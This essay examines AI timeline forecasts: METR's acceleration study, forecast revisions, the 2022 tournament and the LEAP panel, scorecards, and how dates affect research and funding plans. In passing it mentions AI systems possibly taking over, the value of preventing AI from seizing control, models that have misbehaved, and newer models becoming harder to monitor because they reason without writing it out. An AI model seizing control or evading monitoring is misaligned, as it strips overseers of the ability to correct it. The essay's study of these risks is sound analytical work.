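With no extra computation for experiments, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a factor of 12. Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

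Others revised their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, said AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought people were right to move their dates earlier but worried that some had gone too far, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility.

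Tadepalli (2026), who had at first endorsed METR's findings, makes the most detailed case against the new dates in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that the study concerns only AI research. Many people who predict later dates already accept that AI may automate its own development. They doubt that it would then quickly master other work, where data are scarcer and results are harder to judge, and METR did not study that step.

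Tadepalli also questions how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but not faster growth in computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. If computation for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could make progress 1.24 times as fast. He also does not believe the reports from Anthropic's staff, because even a sevenfold gain in researchers' speed would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers more concretely what they would give up to keep its newest models instead of an older one. The median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computation, which Tadepalli converts to a gain of only about 1.3 times.

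The strength of these objections depends on which of METR's figures is right. If the pace of progress has doubled, extra experiments would account for a factor of 1.24, leaving 1.6 (2 ÷ 1.24), and AI could account for most of that. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure obtained by including other companies' models, the remainder is only 1.13, close to the 1.10–1.12 that Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's answers. His last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's newest public models had caught up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, although he had assumed that its internal models were weaker. That is hard to explain if a company's progress depends mainly on how much its own AI helps its researchers.

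### What frequent revision shows

Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, although critics often treat a changed date as an admission of failure. Repeated revisions in the same direction can be a sign of poor forecasting, however, because good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds.

Suppose Fiona gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and expects an important test result next month that is equally likely to be good or bad. If a good result would raise her estimate to 50%, a bad one has to lower it to 30%, so that the average remains 40%:

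0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%

If a forecaster expects to be at 50% whatever the result, she already has reason to say 50% today. Over many forecasts, upward and downward changes should therefore balance. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly, or giving in to some pressure that weakens a little each year.

This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, a median date can drift later without bias, but this cannot explain repeated moves to earlier dates.

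Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, five in that direction would have had a 1 in 32 chance. Some of his reasons also suggest he could have moved sooner. In 2021 he kept his date late because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards early ones. In 2024 he moved it partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI soon. Cotra also moved her date earlier, from 2050 to 2040, and later wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts she had made in January 2026 about AI's programming ability looked much too conservative a month later.

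A run of changes in the same direction is weaker evidence of a forecasting failure when the changes are of unequal size. Someone waiting for a breakthrough may lower their estimate slightly every month that nothing happens, and occasionally raise it by a lot. Several forecasters moving together also don't count as several separate failures. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and the researchers who moved their survey date by thirteen years were partly reacting to the same language models.

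A large change in a forecast can also suggest that the earlier estimate was wrong. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 4% chance, that estimate should later rise to 50% or more at most 8% of the time (4 ÷ 50). Otherwise, such events would happen more than 4% of the time. The AI Futures Project first gave a 1.7-fold speed-up less than a 4% chance and later treated it as probably real, a change that should be rare. One case could be bad luck, but this one fits the project's own conclusion that its model was faulty.

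Forecasters can also change their minds too much. If a forecaster initially gives an event a 50% chance, the squares of all the changes in the forecast until the outcome is known should add up to 0.25 on average. A single swing of 40 percentage points adds 0.16, so anyone who repeatedly swings between 30% and 70% is probably overreacting to the news. Kokotajlo's dates moved later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026, which is evidence against a constant bias in one direction but may be a sign of overreaction. Tadepalli had the same worry about the response to METR's study, calling that response "suspiciously asymmetric".

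Mowshowitz suspected the opposite, that many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress for months, and he asked what they had expected METR to find. If he was right, they could have predicted their own change of mind. Simply continuing the trend would still be a mistaken way to correct for slow updating. In April 2025 a reader who noticed Lifland's five moves might have taken a few more years off his median of 2031, but by November Lifland had moved it to 2035.

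## Short-range forecasts scored against events

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, and a revised date is not necessarily a better one. To find out who forecasts AI well, researchers ask people about events between a few months and eight years away, then check the answers when the time comes. A common measure is the Brier score:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Three years earlier, a group of experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and a group of superforecasters had given it 2.3%. If each group counts as one forecaster, the experts score (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 and the superforecasters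 (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95. Someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. If the AI systems had failed, both groups would have scored below 0.01. A single unexpected result can give a careful forecaster a bad score, so a fair test needs many questions.

### The tournament of 2022

Those two forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that both groups have some claim to know about humanity's future, the experts because they know the subjects and the superforecasters because they have been accurate over short periods. Participants went through four stages of discussion, and the rules rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved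 other participants' forecasts.

The participants answered 172 questions, some about risks as far away as 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 with known outcomes. Four of those 38 were about what AI systems could do, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

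| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying each column shows how strongly the results favour the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters':

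(0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086) ÷ (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) ≈ 65

They were not independent, since all four followed from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to three, which is much weaker evidence.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. This was partly because both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A general tendency to expect more progress would explain why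 the experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology, even if they had no special insight into either.

Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

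### The LEAP panel

The Institute now runs a continuing version, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the panel that put AGI at 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by the US government.

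The panel has answered a new set of questions every month since June 2025 and is due to continue for three years. Experts wrote out their reasons and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, compared with 16 minutes for the 2016 survey of AI researchers. For most quantities they give a range as well as a median. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and saw a 75% chance that it would assist with at least 9%.

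Murphy and colleagues used these ranges to calculate that about 49% of the total variation in the forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers and 51% from disagreement between experts. Even someone who knew which expert to believe would therefore still face about half the uncertainty.

In the first surveys, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, and the public expected less than either. Since then, the superforecasters have changed their forecasts the most. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. By then the superforecasters also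 gave earlier dates than the experts for AGI and for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks. Their poor results on AI in the 2022 tournament may therefore poorly predict the errors they would make now.

### A share reported as a probability

One of LEAP's most quoted results was misreported. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. But panelists had estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened.

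That percentage can differ greatly from the expert's own probability. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The blogger titotal works through a similar case in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and points out that the best answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores by squared error, so the best answer is the average, 36%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

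Inferring an expert's belief from their answer is also unreliable. On the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% believes that rapid progress has a 4% chance. If only 10% of the panel would choose the wrong scenario, the same answer implies a 16% chance. Few panelists probably did any of this arithmetic, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

The Institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format because researchers can score a prediction about the panel, while people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. It also said the error didn't affect the report's five main findings. titotal accepted both points but wanted a direct question alongside the scorable one. A direct question would be worth the extra minute it adds to the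 survey, because most readers want to know what experts think will happen, and nobody can work that out from the published figure. The panel's AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

### Todd's scoring in October 2026

Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panel member, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that AI had progressed faster than almost everyone expected. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate. By his account, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and most company leaders slightly overestimated it.

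| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, most panelists lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most panelists about 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
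| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Fewer than a quarter of LEAP's experts had expected a FrontierMath score of 90% or more even by 2030. The last row shows that *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive forecasts available, was still too low on revenue, although events overall moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted.

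In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what AI's time horizon would be by the end of the year, meaning the length of software task it could complete 80% of the time. The record was then an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, which was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

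Todd also scored his own forecasts, which were mostly faster than the panel's. Three outcomes fell within his ranges, and the other two came much sooner than he expected. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI reached 40% a year before that. He says he made these errors partly because in early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He says he also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who treats the first rise as a gain of two points will expect the next step to be equally small.

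The date of Todd's review biases it towards his conclusion. In October 2026, an end-of-year forecast could be proved too slow but not yet too fast. The superforecasters' figure of $90 billion was proved too low when revenue passed it in July, while Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading companies, which he suspects is too high, can't be scored until January. Lists of failed singularity dates have the opposite bias. The timing of the review cannot explain the whole result, though, because the FrontierMath score would have been a large surprise at any time before 2030.

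The ranking of company leaders also needs care. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen. He calls that only a little too optimistic, which is fair over such short periods, but it means that some promises took three times as long as stated. At that ratio, something predicted to take four years would take twelve. Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars took much more than three times as long as he said.

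### Forecasts for 2025

A review by Epoch AI avoids the timing problem because it covers forecasts for the end of 2025 and appeared after that date. The forecasts come from a survey by the website AI Digest, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

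| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
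| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, and one was too high. They look much better than the forecasts Todd reviewed, partly because of who answered and partly because the survey happened to close at a lucky time. While it was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, Epoch AI would have reported a large underestimate instead of a nearly perfect forecast.

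The largest benchmark error, on Cybench, arose partly because the questionnaire understated the best existing score. It gave 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%, which AI Digest did not know. Forecasters who started from 35% had to predict a larger gain to be accurate.

Respondents were worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated AI revenue. The figure they started from was also out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true starting point at about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, well short of the result. Respondents also greatly overestimated how many Americans would be worried about technology.

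How a forecast question is resolved can depend heavily on who judges it. On one question, respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would report a high risk of its models helping people to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI then replaced the rating system. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues said they would have to leave the question unresolved, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because a newer model seemed to meet the old standard.

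### A sceptic's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are dated "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and some "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050 (Brooks, 2019). He leaves the original wording unchanged and colour-codes each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

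Reviewing his 2018 predictions eight years later, Brooks (2026) judged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he had done well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027. Electric cars' share was below 8.5% in 2025. He also admits that he missed some rapid growth, such as the rise in SpaceX's total Falcon 9 launches from 46 when he wrote his list to 582 eight years later.

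Predictions in Brooks's format are easier to get right than they look. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so it can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. A person who said it about every difficult technology would be right most of the time. Brooks is aware of this, and in 2019 he planned a separate colour for events that were still far off long after his earliest date.

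Some of his verdicts are also generous. He predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict judge could mark the prediction wrong.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks settled seven more of his predictions early. Six were "no earlier than" dates, and he thought nothing could now happen fast enough to prove them wrong. The seventh, that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026, failed because both companies in the business had paused their flights. Nineteen predictions remain open, including those closest to human-level AI: a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog (not before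 2048), and one that understands its own existence as well as a six-year-old understands people (not in his lifetime). Brooks's record is therefore good evidence about how slowly cars, robots and rockets come into use, but it hardly tests his views about machine intelligence.

### Where slow change was the right forecast

Brooks attributes his success to recognizing that new research ideas, publicity, large-scale use of a technology and changes in the world economy all move at different rates. He thinks people go wrong by assuming that one will keep up with another. The tournament's results on climate questions fit this explanation, since forecasters overestimated how quickly companies would build new plants and machines.

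Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. In early 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". AI has affected growth, but largely through spending on data centres and equipment rather than by making the rest of the economy more productive. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025.

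The GDP forecasts were correct, but they are weak evidence of who understands AI. People who expected AGI by 2030 gave the same answer as people who expected it decades later, and an algorithm that assumed no change would have given it too.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the dating of insight

Mathematics is the clearest case of forecasters expecting progress to be slower than it was. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used mathematics to explain why some events are harder to date than others. They thought people are fairly good at predicting how long "grind" will take. Project managers can often estimate how long a project will take if they are not working on it themselves. Video games usually come out late, but seldom absurdly late, even though making them takes creativity. The steady improvement of computer chips is the extreme case, because the work of thousands of engineers averages out to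 a smooth curve.

Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem. Armstrong and Sotala allowed only that its age hinted that a solution was not close. A crude rule turns that hint into a number: a problem that has stood for *n* years has an *n* ÷ (*n* + *t*) chance of standing for another *t*. In 2012 the hypothesis was 153 years old, so the chance of a proof by 2026 was

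1 − 153 ÷ (153 + 14) ≈ 8%

The same rule gives a median date of 2165.

People who knew a lot about AI did not forecast much better. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem of this kind was about 2054. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected one soon. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

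According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said Claude far outpaced him near the end.

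The surveyed researchers' date was 28 years too late. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance of a solution during 2025. His forecast was less than a year too early, ignoring his condition that a particular series of OpenAI models would find the solution. A list of expired AI predictions can include McLau's but never the researchers', because the event came before their deadline.

This partly supports Armstrong and Sotala's claim that nobody could predict when such an insight would come, since hardly anyone did. But they were thinking of human mathematicians, whose supply of ideas changes slowly. When a machine produces the ideas, the supply depends on computing power, training and money, all of which count as grind. It may then be possible to predict roughly how many open problems AI will solve in a year without knowing which ones, as insurers do with house fires.

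That is easier to say in hindsight. Todd knew that FrontierMath scores were rising quickly, but he still expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. He could not have learned the size of that gap from the benchmark. The scores were a reason to take an early solution seriously, but they were not enough to predict its date.

### From benchmarks to superintelligence

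People still disagree about whether a good record on such questions should make a forecaster more credible about superintelligence. Armstrong and Sotala thought it should add some credibility, because correctly predicting the steps towards AI is some evidence that a person understands the subject.

A short-range result can also undermine the reasoning behind a long-range date. Someone who predicted human-level AI in 2060 because they expected AI to be solving school-level problems in 2026 has lost their main argument. If the surveyed researchers thought a famous mathematical problem would take until 2054 because it required the most advanced reasoning, its early solution suggests that AI in general is further along than they believed. The revenue figures also suggest this, since companies are paying for AI to do real work.

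The direct evidence gives no reason to favour the long-range forecasts of people who did well on short-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Epoch AI's review also found no clear link between accuracy about 2025 and people's dates for HLMI. Both tests are limited, since the first concerned risks rather than dates and the second covered only one year.

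One explanation is that people with very different dates can agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about what high scores mean. If both predict the same score for next year, the result cannot favour either date over the other. METR (2025) found the same kind of disagreement in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. METR asked them to suppose that AI had reached certain levels in AI research, and to predict how much faster progress would become and how society would change.

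Benchmark tasks are also simpler than the work they represent. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a solution written by a human expert, and AI passed that score in 2025 without replacing AI researchers. The tasks give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas a real research project may involve millions of lines of code. Quick feedback may also make mathematics a special case. A computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI can try an enormous number of ideas and find out which ones work. Business strategies and theories of history can't be checked this way. On this view, the researchers' error shows that they misjudged mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will surpass people at everything.

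The second set of arguments seems stronger for late dates that depend on slow progress in messy work or in the physical world, where forecasts of slow change have mostly held up. It does not support late dates that depended on AI being unable to reason at a high level.

The 2022 tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030. One of its questions was whether Nick Bostrom would have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance while experts gave it 9%. An affirmation would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. The absence of one would be only 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast (99 ÷ 91), so four more years without AGI would provide very little evidence about which group forecast better.

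## Decisions that depend on a date

Forecasters usually say that dates matter because the best choice of research project, career, grant or policy depends on how much time is left. People who make such choices therefore rely on some date, even if they never state it. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2014 that some work against global catastrophes, such as building a research field, does most good early, while other work does more good later.

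Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) applies this thinking to AI. He focuses on when AI becomes powerful enough to change civilisation, because that change is likely to disrupt plans whose benefits come after it. His median is 2038, but he gives a 10% chance that it happens within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

### Choosing between two projects

Suppose a researcher, Hannah, can work on one of two safety projects. One takes two years and is worth 10 points, while the other takes ten years and is worth more. Each project is worthless if human-level AI arrives before she finishes it, so its expected value is its full value times the chance that she finishes first.

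An early forecast puts the chance of AI arriving at 20% within two years and 75% within ten. A late forecast puts it at 5% and 40%. The two-year project is worth 8 points under the early forecast (0.8 × 10) and 9.5 under the late one (0.95 × 10).

| Full value of the ten-year project | Expected value, early forecast | Expected value, late forecast | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.75 | 9 | Two-year, on both forecasts |
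| 20 | 5 | 12 | Two-year if early, ten-year if late |
| 40 | 10 | 24 | Ten-year, on both forecasts |

Under the early forecast, the ten-year project is the better choice if it is at least 3.2 times as valuable as the other (0.8 ÷ 0.25). Under the late forecast, 1.6 times is enough (0.95 ÷ 0.6). Hannah needs to know which forecast is right only if the ten-year project is between 1.6 and 3.2 times as valuable as the other.

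Ord does a similar calculation for books, which he thinks take about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he says that losing even half of a project's value matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. Few people have options that differ that much. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI.

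Real forecasts can also lead to opposite career advice. *Timelines to what?*, an essay on planning, gives the example of a student who could take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make the student 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036. Without AI, the student would do the equivalent of 11.2 years' work by that date (8 × 1.4), compared with 10 without the degree, a gain of 1.2 years.

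If the student's work stops mattering once AI arrives, the degree is worth doing only if AI does not arrive before about the end of 2033. Ord reports the probabilities that Daniel Kokotajlo gave, as of March 2026, for AI arriving in each US presidential term. These terms happen to match the stages of the student's career. The last column below approximates Ord's own forecast, and the effects are calculated as if AI arrives in the middle of each period.

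| When AI arrives | Effect of the degree, in years of work | Kokotajlo | Roughly Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | −1 | 28% | 10% |
| 2029–2032 | −1.2 | 35% | 15% |
| 2033–2036 | +0.4 | 13% | 20% |
| Later | +1.2 | 24% | 55% |
| Average effect | | −0.4 | +0.5 |

The student should skip the degree if Kokotajlo is right and take it if Ord is right. But the calculation gives equal weight to every year of work before AI arrives, and *Timelines to what?* argues for giving more weight to years when the person can influence important decisions. A policy adviser might do the most good in the last year or two before AI arrives. If those years are 2027 and 2028, the student would lose much more by taking the degree than the table shows.

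*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that preventing AI from seizing control would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a very early transition is more likely to leave power in a few hands. Someone who could reduce the risk of AI seizing control by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to reduce it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. If they also thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027, they would have to reduce it by up to three points.

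Two people can agree on every date and still be right to make different plans. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start now may well do more good by preparing for superintelligent AI arriving early, before many others have joined in. Donors may do better to aim for 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. Forethought acknowledges that these are rough guesses about the value of the whole future.

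### Plans that people have changed

The clearest case of a funder changing course is ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. Its Safeguarded AI programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools for proving that systems are safe. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the selection. David Dalrymple, who was running the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the agency moved £18 million to the tools themselves.

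Hannah's ten-year project loses its value if she finishes too late, whereas the team's work would have lost value because AI companies were about to do it anyway. Dalrymple also needed to forecast only particular abilities over the next year or two, which is much easier than forecasting human-level AI.

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is spending faster. It committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It approved one $10 million grant, for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. The reasons given in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) include earlier expected dates and a predicted wave of new donations, which Coefficient Giving wants organisations to be ready to use. The earlier dates had a more direct effect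 on how it finds projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, says that as timelines shortened, Coefficient Giving's staff closed an open call for proposals and spent more time finding founders for organisations they thought were missing.

*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that predicted dates for advanced AI influenced the gift to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, including some that provide malaria nets. But the donor's stated reasons, as quoted there, have more to do with the volatile value of AI investments and AI's potential to transform global health than with any particular date.

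Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, is a less certain example of a decision that depends on a date. The company's head, Dario Amodei, had written of the chance to understand models before they become overwhelmingly powerful, which gives the research a deadline. In December 2026 the team said it had moved away from trying to explain models completely, towards safety work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives reasons that would apply whenever AGI arrives. Models have misbehaved in ways that someone needs to investigate, newer models are harder to monitor from outside because they solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and explaining a model completely had proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, and *A Pragmatic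 Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working directly on problems that must be solved for AGI to go well.

The US government has begun to plan for AGI without committing to a date. A defence law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI by April 2026 and report to Congress by the end of January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). According to Lawfare, the committee of senior officials must forecast AI development and plan for systems such as AGI, which the law does not define. Without a definition, the committee could produce a date that nobody can compare with other forecasts. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon.

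The AI Futures Project goes furthest in basing policy on a forecast date. In November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic led the project's forecasters to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make an SAR safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Ordinary research and better security might solve both problems by 2035, but if SAR is a year away, a pause may be the only way to gain enough time.

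### Actions that make sense on any date

Many actions are worth taking whichever plausible date is right, which is a reason to spend less time arguing about dates. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, thinks work on US government policy matters on nearly all timelines. Forethought points out that researchers who prepare for an early date can turn to other problems if AI comes late. Coefficient Giving says most of its work "is worth doing even under long timelines", although it is hurrying.

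The case for slowing down AI depends less on the date than the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests. Mowshowitz, who thinks the chance of SAR in 2027 is below 50%, has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it that year, and concludes that "we need more time". Ord expects transformative AI more than a decade later than the project does, but he wants a moratorium on superintelligence too.

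People who agree on which actions are good still have to decide what to do first and how much to spend on it. Delaney thinks that policy work inside AI companies can help even if very little time is left, but that recruiting people to the field takes longer to produce results. Forethought adds that supporting candidates for junior political offices makes sense only if they have years to rise to more powerful ones. Some of the work for a late date takes decades, so it can't wait until the early dates have passed. The date also affects how a government should pursue a moratorium. It can develop new ways to check that other countries are complying if it has ten years, but has to use existing ones if it has only one.

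### Warning signs and conditional plans

Another objection is that people should prepare for events instead of years. AI companies' safety policies often work this way. The company promises to add safeguards before releasing a model if tests show that it has a certain dangerous ability. Nobody has to agree on when a model will gain that ability, and the plan doesn't go out of date just because progress is faster or slower than expected.

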